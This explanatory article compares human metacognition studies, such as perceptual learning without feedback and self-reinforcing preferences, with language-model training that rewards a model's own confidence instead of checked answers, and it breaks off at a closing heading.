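# What human metacognition research predicts about AI systems that learn from their own confidence

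## What does it mean to learn from one's own confidence?

People, animals and some AI systems can learn from experience even without being told whether they were right. One explanation is that learners use their own confidence in place of outside feedback, so that high confidence in an answer strengthens whatever produced it and low confidence weakens it. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this idea in people for more than a decade. Since 2025, AI researchers have trained language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a similar way.

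A radiologist who looks for tumours in mammograms, for example, can get a decisive answer only through surgery, as Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018) point out in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*. Most of the people she screens will never have surgery. Bröker, Holt and colleagues (2024) add in *Demystifying unsupervised learning* that radiologists start with supervised training but get less feedback later, often without learning whether a diagnosis was correct. A radiologist still reads thousands more images over her career, and each one can change her habits, for better or worse.

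In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems without the answer key. The model generated several solutions to each problem, and training then made the solutions with the highest confidence more likely in future. On two mathematics tests, the model's scores rose about three-quarters as much as those of a copy they trained with the answers.

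### Being calibrated and being able to tell right from wrong

Metacognition means monitoring and judging one's own thinking, including how sure one is of an answer. Confidence is a learner's own estimate that its answer is right. A person can state it ("about 80% sure") or leave it unstated. Researchers either prompt a language model to state its confidence or infer it from the model's internal probabilities or from how often repeated attempts at a question agree (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). External feedback is information from outside the learner about whether an answer was right or what it earned, such as a biopsy result or a payment.

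Confidence can be good in two different ways, although people often use "well calibrated" loosely to mean good in general. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a learner's right answers from its wrong ones. A learner can do well on one and poorly on the other. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Ana says "70%" every time, while Ben says "95%" on some questions and "85%" on the others.

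| Learner | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Ben | 95% | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| Ben | 85% | 30 | 10 | 33% |

Ana's calibration is perfect, while Ben's is poor, since his confidence averages 92% and he is right 70% of the time. But only Ben's confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Ana scores 0.5, which is chance, and Ben scores 0.76. Perfect separation would score 1. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives a clearer example, a quiz-taker who gets 60% right and rates every correct answer at 90% and every error at 80%. Her calibration is poor, but anyone who knew how she used the scale could pick out every error from her ratings.

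Now suppose that Ana and Ben have to learn from these answers without an answer key. Ana's confidence can't help her, because it is the same whether she was right or wrong. Ben can treat his 95% answers as probably correct and discount the rest, which leaves him with material that is 86% right instead of 70%. His overconfidence does no harm if he only compares his answers with one another, but if he used a fixed cutoff, such as accepting everything above 80%, he would accept all 30 errors. Metacognitive sensitivity therefore matters more than calibration for learning, though calibration still matters for some uses of confidence, especially when somebody else has to act on the number.

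Ana's trick also occurs in practice. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a language model to estimate its chance of success at each step of simulated household tasks. Only 5.7% of the steps succeeded. During training, the model's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and much of the improvement in calibration came from this drop towards the success rate. A model that always gave the average success rate would have almost no calibration error but couldn't tell a good step from a bad one.

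Hainguerlot and colleagues use the radiologist to explain how confidence can help with learning. Suppose exposure to some chemical raises the risk of breast cancer, and she sees both exposed and unexposed patients. If her diagnoses are fairly accurate, she will find more tumours among the exposed and may eventually notice the pattern. If she can also tell which diagnoses are unreliable, she has better information about who has a tumour and should notice sooner. With perfect metacognitive sensitivity, she would know which patients had tumours without any surgery. If her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy, she can learn only from the diagnoses themselves.

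They tested this prediction on 65 people, who judged which of two circles held more dots and got no feedback. A shape appeared before each pair of circles, and two of the three shapes hinted at the answer. By the end, 35 people had worked out what all three shapes meant. In a separate session, these people had shown higher metacognitive sensitivity, corrected for how well they did the dot task. They averaged 0.97, where 1 is the theoretical ideal, and the rest averaged 0.76. The difference is modest (p = 0.04) and the study is correlational, though the link held when the researchers controlled for memory and task accuracy.

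The radiologist has only two possible answers, tumour or no tumour, so if she knows that her diagnosis is wrong, she also knows the right one. Many other problems have more than two possible answers. Someone who doubts their solution to a mathematics problem, for example, knows only that the answer is probably something else.

A learner needs some competence at a task before it can learn from its own confidence. Fleming and Lau observe that a person who performs a two-choice task at chance cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, because the right ones are lucky guesses. If a learner is surer of its mistakes than of its correct answers, learning from confidence reinforces the mistakes.

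### How rewards change a learner

Reinforcement learning is learning from the consequences of one's actions. Most theories of it are based on the prediction error, the difference between the outcome and what the learner expected. Say a button pays one coin 70% of the time, and a player has come to expect 0.7 coins per press. A coin gives a prediction error of +0.3, and no coin gives −0.7. The player then shifts the expectation by a fraction of the error. If that fraction is a tenth, a coin raises the expectation to 0.73, and no coin lowers it to 0.63. An outcome that matches the expectation changes nothing. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* similarly describes people as learning from feedback to the extent that it surprises them.

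People get better at difficult perceptual tasks through practice even when nobody tells them whether their answers were right. *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues, 2016) proposes that, without an outcome to learn from, the brain computes a confidence prediction error, which is present confidence minus the confidence the learner has come to expect from past experience. According to *The value of confidence* (Ptasczynski and colleagues, 2022), brain-imaging studies have consistently found such signals in regions that also respond to errors in predicting rewards.

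Ben's overconfidence need not hurt him, because subtracting the confidence he expects cancels out his general tendency to aim too high. If he has come to expect 92%, an answer he is 95% confident in gives him a signal of +3 points, and one he is 85% confident in gives him −7. Ana expects 70% and always reports 70%, so her signal stays at zero and she learns nothing, even though she is perfectly calibrated.

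Given the text so far, a language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability might fall on "Paris", but in the middle of a hard proof it might spread over dozens of tokens. Software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. A rollout is one complete answer that the model generates to a question during training. Because the tokens are picked at random, the same question can produce many different rollouts, some right and some wrong.

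Reinforcement learning adjusts the model by scoring rollouts. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which a program compares the model's answer with the known correct one and gives a reward, for instance 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues used a common method that generates a group of rollouts for each question, seven in their main experiments, and compares each reward with the group's average. If four of the seven are right, the average is 0.57, so each right rollout scores 0.43 above average and each wrong one 0.57 below. The method rescales these differences, then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in above-average rollouts more probable and those in below-average rollouts less probable. It also penalizes large departures from the starting model.

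To train on confidence, Zhao and colleagues kept this method and changed only the reward. They scored each rollout by how sharply the model's probabilities favoured particular tokens as it generated the text. The method still subtracts the group's average, so a model that was equally sure of every rollout would get no signal, like Ana. The similarity to the confidence prediction error is inferred from the arithmetic rather than shown by experiment, and it is only partial. A person's baseline comes from past experience, perhaps over many different questions, whereas the model's comes from its other attempts at the same question. Knowing that algebra is easier than geometry therefore doesn't help the model in this kind of training. Its confidence has to separate right from wrong answers to the same problem, which may well be harder.

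Some AI researchers have themselves drawn the comparison with people, though only in passing. *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (2025) describes model confidence as "mirroring human cognition", in which confidence serves as an internal estimate of reliability when there is no outside supervision. Steyvers and Peters, in a preprint of their review, mention confidence prediction errors while discussing how better metacognition might help AI systems learn.

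### Why developers want to train without answers

Correct answers cost money, and harder questions cost more to answer. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports on a project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering specialist questions, such as how to test variants in regulatory DNA. Each question took about two hours, so each answer cost roughly $200. OpenAI used the answers to improve its models. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

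Automatic checking helps in mathematics and programming, but Zhao and colleagues note that somebody still has to supply the solutions or write thorough tests, and that many open-ended tasks have no such check. Questions without supplied answers are plentiful. If a model could learn from those alone, developers could expand training by adding computing power, without paying more people to write solutions and tests.

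The other problem is that reliable answers may be infeasible to obtain at any price. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is increasingly the case as models reach or pass human experts in specialised fields, and it calls the whole difficulty the "supervision bottleneck". Like the radiologist, a model in that position would keep making judgments that nobody around it could readily check.

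Learning from one's own confidence adds no new facts about the world, because the confidence comes from the same learner, with the same knowledge, as the answer. It can, however, help the learner make better use of what it already knows. For example, if a model solves a problem correctly in four attempts out of seven, training that favours those four could make it solve the problem reliably. He et al. describe this kind of learning as amplifying a model's existing preferences. They find that it works when the model's initial confidence lines up with correctness and fails badly when it does not. Bröker et al. similarly argue that people strengthen their own predictions when feedback is missing, and gain or lose depending on how accurate those predictions were.

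If both are right, the outcome depends on the learner's state before the feedback stops and how that state fits the task, not only on the human brain or the training method. A recurring question in both literatures is therefore when confidence carries enough information about correctness for a learner to learn from it.

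## Can people learn a perceptual skill with confidence as their only feedback?

To test their idea that confidence prediction errors guide perceptual learning, Guggenmos and colleagues had 29 young women practise judging the tilt of a faint striped patch in visual noise, which looks like the static on an old television. The patch appeared for a tenth of a second, away from where the women were looking, and leaned 20 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise from an axis. Some trained with a horizontal axis and the rest with a vertical one. After each patch, the participant set a slider to show how confident she was and then reported the tilt. Most studies ask for the answer first, but this one reversed the order because making a choice can inflate people's confidence in it. Nobody ever told the participants whether they were right.

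The researchers measured skill by the contrast threshold, the contrast at which a person gets about 80% of the answers right. A lower threshold means the person can do the task with a fainter patch. Over nine rounds of training in a brain scanner, 432 trials in total, the average threshold fell from 8.64% to 7.68%, a drop of about a ninth. Tests a week before and a day after the training showed a clear improvement on the trained axis and none on the other. Familiarity with the slider and buttons can't fully explain this improvement, because it would have helped on both axes. The advantage for the trained axis was still statistically significant ten weeks later, but only barely (p = 0.047).

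Participants' accuracy also rose steadily with their confidence, from close to chance when confidence was lowest. They could therefore have learned from their confidence, but it is harder to establish that they did. Guggenmos and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such learning might work, then looked for the model's signals in the brain.

### A model that learns from confidence

The model starts with two detectors, one for clockwise and one for anticlockwise tilt. Software that imitates the early stages of human vision computes how strongly each picture, including its noise, should activate them. Each detector connects to two decision units, one for each answer. Its connection to the matching unit has a signal weight, and its connection to the opposite unit has a noise weight. Each decision unit multiplies its two inputs by their weights and adds the results.

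In an example trial with invented numbers, the clockwise detector registers 0.6 and the anticlockwise detector 0.4. Both signal weights are 1 and both noise weights are 0.5. The clockwise unit's activity is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the anticlockwise unit's is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The difference, 0.1 in favour of clockwise, is the decision value. Its sign determines which answer is more likely, and its size determines confidence. If the scaling factor is 7, confidence is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

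Suppose that the model answers "clockwise" and that expected confidence was 0.5. The confidence prediction error is then 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. The model uses it to change the two weights that lead into the chosen unit:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × confidence prediction error × detector activity × activity of the chosen unit

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change like this:

| Connection to the clockwise unit | Old weight | Change | New weight |
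| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the clockwise detector (signal) | 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.0096 | 1.0096 |
| From the anticlockwise detector (noise) | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0064 | 0.5064 |

Expected confidence also moves partway towards 0.7 before the next trial. When Guggenmos and colleagues fitted the model to their data, they calculated the prediction error from each participant's reported confidence.

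The noise weight went up too, but accuracy depends on the gap between the signal and noise weights. With the starting weights, the decision value equals that gap (0.5) times the difference between the two detectors (0.2), so a wider gap gives the same faint tilt a larger effect on the decision value. Here the gap for the clockwise unit grew from 0.5 to 0.5032. On an ambiguous trial, the detectors register almost the same amount, confidence is lower than expected, and both weights fall by nearly equal amounts, so the gap barely changes. Over many trials, clear patches widen the gap and ambiguous ones pull both weights back down. In the fitted model, signal weights rose across the training and noise weights fell, and the participants with the largest changes tended to improve the most.

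The rule does not use the right answer. Suppose the patch in the example leaned anticlockwise, but random noise made it look clockwise. The model would be confidently wrong, yet the update would still strengthen the correct link between the clockwise detector and the clockwise answer. The error would come from the noise rather than the weights, so it would do little lasting harm.

If the weights instead started the wrong way round, with noise weights of 1 and signal weights of 0.5, the same picture would produce a confident "anticlockwise". The rule would then add 0.0096 to the noise weight and only 0.0064 to the signal weight, so each confident answer would make the model more reliably wrong. This follows from the equations, but the experiment did not test it. The participants were unlikely to start in that state, because before the first test they had practised on 128 patches at full contrast,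 where the tilt is easy to see. According to the researchers' reply to the journal's reviewers, these clear examples gave participants something to judge the faint ones against.

In the fitted model, a typical participant's expected confidence moved just over half of the way towards her latest confidence on every trial. At that rate, the three most recent trials make up about 90% of the expectation. It therefore reflects her confidence on the last few patches more than a settled view of how good she is at the task.

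### Confidence signals in the brain

The ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, responds when people expect a reward and when a reward is larger or smaller than they expected. Guggenmos and colleagues found the same pattern for confidence. Before the patch appeared, activity in this region was higher when the model's expected confidence was higher. Once the patch appeared, activity followed the confidence prediction error. This relationship remained strong after the researchers accounted for how much tilt each picture contained, which suggests that clearer patches alone did not cause both the confidence and the brain response.

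Participants whose striatum followed the prediction error more closely also tended to learn more. The correlation was 0.40 on the left side of the brain (p = 0.016, one-tailed) and 0.27 on the right (p = 0.08). This is modest evidence from 29 people, and the researchers acknowledged to their reviewers that brain imaging cannot show that the signal causes the learning. Participants' average confidence had almost no correlation with how much they learned (0.07), as one would expect if the brain subtracts a baseline.

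A confidence signal in the striatum need not drive learning, however. *Ventral striatal activity correlates with memory confidence for old- and new-responses* reports that activity there also tracks people's confidence when they judge whether they have seen something before. More direct evidence comes from an earlier learning experiment that Daniel-Weiner (2012) ran with her supervisor, Stefan Pollmann, and describes in *The influence of different forms of outcome information on the neural substrates*. Eighteen people learned to sort line patterns into two categories. They studied labelled examples and, in between, sorted new patterns without feedback while rating their confidence. Over four sessions, their error rate fell from 25.9% to 7.3%.

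During the tests without feedback, activity in parts of the striatum tracked the confidence prediction error, as Guggenmos and colleagues later found in a similar way. But Daniel-Weiner found no significant improvement between the first and last fifth of the trials in each test block, so the labelled examples could account for all of the learning. The gains within a block may have been too small to detect, but the experiment shows that the signal can occur without any detectable improvement.

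### The staircase behind the scenes

Guggenmos and colleagues didn't tell participants the right answers, but the computer running the experiment used them throughout. In half of the training trials, it adjusted the contrast with a staircase, a standard way to keep a task at a chosen difficulty. The patch became slightly fainter after two correct answers in a row, and clearer after a mistake, by a step almost twice as large. These steps balance out when a person gets 80.35% of the answers right, so accuracy stayed near that level even as participants improved.

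These adjustments don't seem to have acted as feedback. A participant who noticed the patches getting fainter could have concluded that she was doing well, but Guggenmos and colleagues report that participants said afterwards they had been unaware of the procedure. The random noise already made some patches much easier to see than others, which helped to hide the adjustments.

The staircase kept the task in a range where confidence was useful. Participants would have been guessing if the patches had been too faint, with no useful confidence to learn from, and if the patches had been very clear, they would have been right and sure of it nearly every time, with little left to learn. The experiment therefore shows that people can improve without feedback when somebody who knows the answers sets the difficulty. A radiologist doesn't have this help, because nobody adjusts the difficulty of the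 images she sees.

The journal's reviewers asked what would happen if easy and hard patches were mixed. Guggenmos and colleagues conceded that this could be a problem for their model. After a run of easy patches, expected confidence is high. A hard patch that the participant sees unusually well, and should learn a lot from, may still produce less confidence than expected, so the model weakens the connections it should strengthen. They pointed to an experiment by Seitz and colleagues (2006), in which mixing difficulty levels without feedback abolished learning. They also noted that mixing different patterns or difficulties can impede learning even with feedback. Mixing is not always harmful, though, and easy trials have helped learners in some other experiments.

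### Using confidence when feedback is available

Outside the laboratory, people often get feedback only some of the time. They could then ignore their confidence and wait for the more reliable feedback. *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* (Balsdon, Pisauro and Philiastides, 2024) tested whether they do. On each of 300 trials, 23 people watched a cloud of dots for about a third of a second, judged whether it was drifting left or right, and could then bet on their answer. They gained a point for a right answer and lost a point for a wrong one, or two points if they had bet. On a random half of the trials, they saw how many points they had won or lost. On the other half, they saw two question marks, a cue to work out for themselves how they had probably done.

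Here too the experimenters used the true answers to control the difficulty. After each block of 50 trials, they changed the share of dots moving in the same direction to keep accuracy between 55% and 75%. They also excluded four people who scored below 55%. By the last block, the share of dots moving together was about 10 percentage points lower than in the first, but people's ability to tell leftward from rightward motion had not fallen significantly. This suggests they had learned, although they could have learned entirely from the trials with feedback.

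Balsdon and colleagues examined what people learned from trials without feedback by looking at what they did next. When the same direction came up again, people were more likely to repeat their answer after winning points than after losing them. Similarly, on trials without feedback, they were more likely to repeat an answer they had bet on than one they had not. The measure subtracts how often people repeated an answer when the direction had changed, so a habit of pressing the same button would not produce this pattern.

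The researchers then compared three models of learning. One learned only from feedback, another used confidence when feedback was missing, and the third used confidence on every trial. The third fitted best, which suggests that people use their confidence even when they are about to see the result. Confidence may add information because it can distinguish a narrow decision from an easy one, while feedback shows only whether the answer was right. Balsdon and colleagues offer the models only as support for the behavioural result, since none of the three reproduced everything that people did. A change in the next answer also doesn't necessarily mean that skill has improved. Because trials with and without feedback alternated at random, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from those without it.

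The brain data complicate the parallel between confidence and reward. In this experiment, the signal for results that people had to infer appeared in the upper (dorsal) striatum, while the signal for results that they saw appeared in the lower (ventral) striatum, where Guggenmos and colleagues had found their confidence signal. Balsdon and colleagues suggest that the signals for inferred and seen results come together in a neighbouring region, the external globus pallidus, but they describe the evidence as a small effect that needs closer study.

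### Could practice alone explain the improvement?

Repeated exposure alone can improve perception. *Dual mechanisms governing reward-driven perceptual learning* describes a 2001 experiment by Watanabe and colleagues in which people did a demanding task in the middle of a screen while dots moved around the edges. The dots were irrelevant to the task and only 5% of them moved in a consistent direction, yet there was evidence that people had learned that direction. *Learning by Exposure in the Visual System* reports that passive exposure produced faster and more general learning than practice did. Guggenmos and colleagues' participants saw only one axis during training, so exposure could explain why they improved on that axis alone.

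At least some learning from exposure seems to need no reward signal, and so presumably no confidence signal either. *Perceptual learning of task-irrelevant features depends on the sensory context* found learning from faint motion that never coincided with internal rewards, such as the satisfaction of getting the main task right. Pascucci, Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Monetary Reward Modulates Task-Irrelevant Perceptual Learning for Invisible Stimuli*, did find some support for the idea that exposure works through such rewards. People learned more about patterns too faint to notice when the task they were doing at the time was worth more money, even though they were paid only at the end.

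Another possibility is Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger whenever the units at both ends are active together. Guggenmos and colleagues' rule already includes this, because it multiplies the detector's activity by the decision unit's. Replacing the prediction error with a fixed positive number, such as 0.2, removes confidence from the rule and leaves the result of the worked trial unchanged. Ambiguous trials then raise both weights by similar amounts instead of lowering them, but the gap between the weights still widens, and the model still improves.

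The noise weights would rise in this version, whereas they fell in the fitted model. This difference doesn't show which version is right, because the fitted model already assumes that confidence guides learning. Guggenmos and colleagues did not fit a version without confidence to the same data, so their results do not show that the confidence signal was necessary to explain the improvement.

There is also direct evidence that a Hebbian account can work. In *Comparable Perceptual Learning With and Without Feedback in Non-stationary Context*, Petrov, Dosher and Lu (2004) gave 18 people a similar tilt task without feedback and switched the background noise every two days. People became faster and better at telling the tilts apart. The experiment used three levels of contrast rather than a staircase, so learning without feedback does not seem always to require one. Their fuller report, *Perceptual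 learning without feedback in non-stationary contexts* (2006), found that people learned almost as well without feedback as with it, though without it they tended more to favour one answer. A Hebbian model with no confidence signal could explain these results.

Exposure alone explains Balsdon and colleagues' results less well, because people saw the same kinds of dots whether or not they went on to bet. A Hebbian account explains them better. People tend to bet when the evidence is strong, and strong evidence also makes the active units more active, which changes the weights more. Confident trials would therefore influence later answers more, even if the brain never used confidence as a signal. Neither Balsdon and colleagues nor Guggenmos and colleagues separated confidence from the strength of the evidence behind it.

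Other studies, which compare people or training methods, have had mixed results. In *The Effect of Confidence Rating on a Primary Visual Task*, Bonder and Gopher (2019) had people practise finding the gap in a briefly shown ring. One group rated their confidence after each of the 200 practice trials, another paused for the same length of time, and a third did neither. In 400 later trials without ratings, the group that had rated their confidence was the most accurate. All three groups had the same number of practice trials, so exposure does not explain the difference. But the ratings may have helped only by making people pay closer attention.

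*Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning* (Zizlsperger, Kümmel and Haarmeier, 2016) found no sign that confidence guides learning. Thirty people judged the direction of moving dots and bet either 1 or 10 points on each answer. Their thresholds improved by 28%, but their metacognitive sensitivity didn't predict who would improve most, and neither did their confidence after adjusting for initial accuracy. They saw their score change after every trial, so they had little need to rely on confidence, and the researchers warn that it may matter more when there is no feedback. When Hainguerlot and colleagues withheld feedback, people with better metacognitive sensitivity learned more. The null result is still hard to reconcile with Balsdon and colleagues' best-fitting model, in which people use confidence whether or not they get feedback.

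A more decisive experiment would change people's confidence without changing their accuracy, which Guggenmos and colleagues suggest doing by altering the brightness of the pictures. Two groups could then practise at the same accuracy, with one group feeling surer on some trials for reasons unrelated to the tilt. Those trials should have more influence on what that group learns if confidence drives learning, but the extra confidence should make no difference if Hebbian strengthening is enough.

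## What happens to people's choices when feedback stops?

People can get better at judging the tilt of a faint striped patch by practising without feedback, because the patch itself contains some evidence of its tilt. But if people have learned from experience how much each of several symbols pays, and the experimenter then hides the payouts, choosing a symbol again reveals nothing new about its value. An ideal learner would keep the same estimates and the same confidence until the payouts came back.

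In *The value of confidence*, Ptasczynski and colleagues had 64 people play 11 blocks of a game, each with five new symbols. On every trial, they chose between two symbols and rated their confidence from 0 ("Guessing") to 10 ("100% sure"). The chosen symbol then paid out through a scratch card with 50 fields, some of which hid a one-euro coin. The symbols in a block differed in average payout by 3 or 6 euros, depending on the block. But payouts from the same symbol had a standard deviation of 10 euros, so a single card was weak evidence of which symbol was better.

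After 9 to 18 trials, the cards stayed closed for the next 5, 10 or 15 trials. People kept choosing and rating their confidence, knowing that the hidden coins would still count towards their pay. Feedback then returned for the rest of the 27-trial block. For comparison, two blocks had no gap.

People learned from the open cards. They chose the better symbol 63% of the time in the first phase of a block and 77% in the last, and their average confidence rose from 3.3 to 6.1. During the gap, their accuracy did not change (p = 0.726), but their confidence still rose (p = 0.002), and it rose more for the more valuable symbols. Some of the extra confidence seems to have lasted. When feedback returned, confidence was slightly higher (p = 0.032, one-tailed) than in the blocks without a gap, where people had seen more payouts. It averaged 0.58 against 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1.

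The extra confidence people gain during a gap in feedback might make a mistaken preference harder to correct once feedback returns, although Ptasczynski and colleagues did not test this. *Confidence regulates feedback processing during human probabilistic learning* (2024) found that more confident people changed their beliefs less after feedback. When people could pay for more feedback, their decision depended on their confidence rather than their past accuracy.

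They also predicted self-reinforcement, which means learning from one's own answers as if they had been confirmed. People should come to value the symbols they already preferred more and the others less, and their choices should become more consistent. The evidence for this was weaker. People tended to become more consistent when the same pair came up again, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The share of people who were perfectly consistent rose from 19% at a pair's second appearance to 64% at its third, but this probably exaggerates the change. Five symbols make ten pairs, so few pairs can appear three times in 15 trials or fewer, and it is easier to be perfectly consistent over one or two choices than over several.

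People also rated each symbol's value before and after the gap, but the ratings did not spread apart as predicted (p = 0.522). The researchers suggest that many people had already used both ends of the scale, which left no room for more extreme ratings. In an exploratory analysis, the predicted pattern was stronger after longer gaps (p = 0.006).

People are usually more confident when they are more accurate. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, counts well over 50 perceptual studies from the past 15 years in which confidence and accuracy diverged, but says such cases are rare in practice and often only moderate in size. The largest group of these studies alters the images people see. For example, raising the contrast of two overlapping patterns together makes people more confident without making the patterns easier to compare. In the scratch-card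 game, the symbols stayed the same and people kept choosing.

### How a preference can feed itself

While the cards are open, Ptasczynski and colleagues' model learns from payouts in the same way as the player with the coin-paying button:

new value = old value + reward learning rate × (payout − old value)

The average fitted learning rate was 0.21. The learner also keeps track of how confident it usually is, whether or not the cards are open:

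new expected confidence = old expected confidence + confidence learning rate × (confidence − old expected confidence)

When the cards are closed, the confidence prediction error takes the place of the payout:

new value = old value + transfer rate × (confidence − expected confidence)

The perceptual model used the same error to adjust its detectors' connections, whereas here it changes the value of the chosen symbol directly.

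Suppose a person values symbol A at 23 euros and symbol B at 20, with an expected confidence of 0.30. At the average fitted settings, the 3-euro difference gives her a 69% chance of choosing A. The model's confidence is twice the distance of that chance from 50%, or 0.384, which exceeds the expected confidence by 0.084. The model multiplies this prediction error by the transfer rate of 8.31 and adds the result, 0.70 euros, to A's value. The table continues this calculation for three choices of A over B, with the cards closed throughout.

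| Choice | Value of A before | Chance of choosing A | Confidence | Expected confidence | Prediction error | Value of A after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23.00 | 69% | 0.38 | 0.30 | +0.08 | 23.70 |
| 2 | 23.70 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.31 | +0.15 | 24.95 |
| 3 | 24.95 | 79% | 0.58 | 0.33 | +0.25 | 27.03 |

A's lead has grown from 3 euros to 7, and the chance of choosing it next time is 87%. Each step is larger than the last because confidence rises faster than expected confidence, which moves only 14% of the way towards actual confidence after each choice. The experiment switched between pairs, so preferences there would have grown less smoothly. The researchers also fitted the model using the confidence that people reported instead of calculating it from the values.

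Like the perceptual model, this one can strengthen a mistake, for instance if a few lucky cards had put A ahead although B was better. But people in this game were right more often than wrong, so the model predicts that accuracy will rise slightly.

### One expectation or five?

People might keep a separate expectation of confidence for each symbol, or a single one for all their choices. Suppose someone's confidence has settled at 0.8 when she chooses symbol A and at 0.4 when she chooses symbol C, and she chooses each equally often.

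| | Choosing A | Choosing C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prediction error with separate expectations | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |
| Prediction error with a shared expectation | 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |

Separate expectations catch up with her confidence, after which the values stop changing. A shared expectation settles near the average, 0.6, so A gains about 1.7 euros every time she chooses it and C loses as much. This can go on for as long as she keeps making both kinds of choice without feedback. (Language-model training of the kind described earlier is closer to separate expectations, because it compares attempts at the same question.)

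Ptasczynski and colleagues had thought the shared version unlikely because it has no natural point at which preferences stop growing. But it fitted people's choices best, and clearly better than the version with separate expectations (p < 0.001). The periods without feedback lasted at most 15 trials, too short to show whether preferences would keep growing.

### How strong is the evidence for confidence?

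The researchers also fitted four models that did not use confidence. One kept all values fixed during the gap. A devaluation model assumed that people treated a closed card as a payout of zero, so the symbols they chose lost value. It did badly, as the best-fitting rate of loss was exactly zero for 62 of the 64 people. A fixed-boost model raised a symbol's value by the same amount each time a person chose it. A repetition model left people's values alone but assumed they were likely to repeat their last choice for the same pair. Both confidence models fitted better than all four, after a penalty for extra parameters.

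The researchers caution that most of the effects were weak and that self-reinforcement could even be a false positive. Both confidence models and the fixed-boost model predict rising accuracy, which did not occur. However, the predicted rise is at most about one percentage point over ten trials, so the experiment could easily have missed it. The repetition model correctly predicts flat accuracy but cannot explain why confidence rose. The three self-reinforcing models make very similar predictions about values and confidence. They differ mainly in how readily they produce the steeper rise in confidence for valuable symbols, and the shared version does so most readily.

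The confidence models had another advantage, since only they used the confidence ratings. Suppose a person likes A more than a model has estimated from her scratch cards. When she chooses A and rates her confidence at 9 out of 10, a confidence model raises its estimate of A and predicts her next choices better, even if her own opinion of A hasn't changed. A better fit therefore doesn't establish that confidence changed anyone's preferences.

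Choosing something may be enough to make people like it more. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) describes an experiment in which people chose blindly between hidden holiday destinations and afterwards rated them in line with their choices, though they had little reason to be confident in those choices. In Hornsby and Love's own experiment, people chose between political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. They then became more likely to agree with political views that their candidate revealed later. Hornsby and Love explain this with a model that shifts preferences towards past choices without using confidence or outside feedback.

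They also cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a choice the more often they had already repeated it. This is weaker evidence, because the shoppers who liked a product most from the start would also tend to buy it most often.

One way to test the confidence account is to compare easy choices with hard ones. According to Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people come to like what they chose because thinking about the merits of what they rejected is uncomfortable. Hard choices cause more of this discomfort, and people make them with less confidence, so choices made with low confidence should change preferences most. In the confidence models, by contrast, high confidence strengthens a preference and low confidence weakens it. Ptasczynski and colleagues recommend testing this directly. Some evidence from perception favours the confidence account.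 *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox* found that people were more likely to repeat choices they had made with high confidence, though repeating a perceptual judgment need not involve liking anything more.

### Why strengthen a preference without new evidence?

Ptasczynski and colleagues suggest that self-reinforcement might protect memories from fading. Recalling some things can make memories less precise, so people's estimates of the symbols' values may blur during a gap. If memory noise shrank the remembered difference between two symbols from 6 euros to 3, self-reinforcement could widen it again. The person would then divide the symbols more crudely into good and bad, but the division would be harder to forget. Memory noise and self-reinforcement might roughly cancel out, which would explain why accuracy stayed level while confidence rose.

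The experiment did not measure forgetting separately, so this remains a conjecture. People may also lose little accuracy when feedback stops only briefly. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* compared choices with and without feedback after people had learned what the options were worth. Accuracy was 87.2% without feedback and 89.0% with it in one experiment, and 77.2% without and 79.7% with it in another. Only the second difference was statistically significant.

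The researchers also suggest that self-reinforcement is a side effect of a mechanism that helps in other settings, such as perceptual learning. A musician who feels surer than usual about a performance may well have played better, so it makes sense to strengthen whatever produced that performance. The mechanism doesn't help when people choose between symbols with hidden payouts, because feeling surer about a symbol gives them no new information about what it pays.

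### Sure of each choice, unsure of the total

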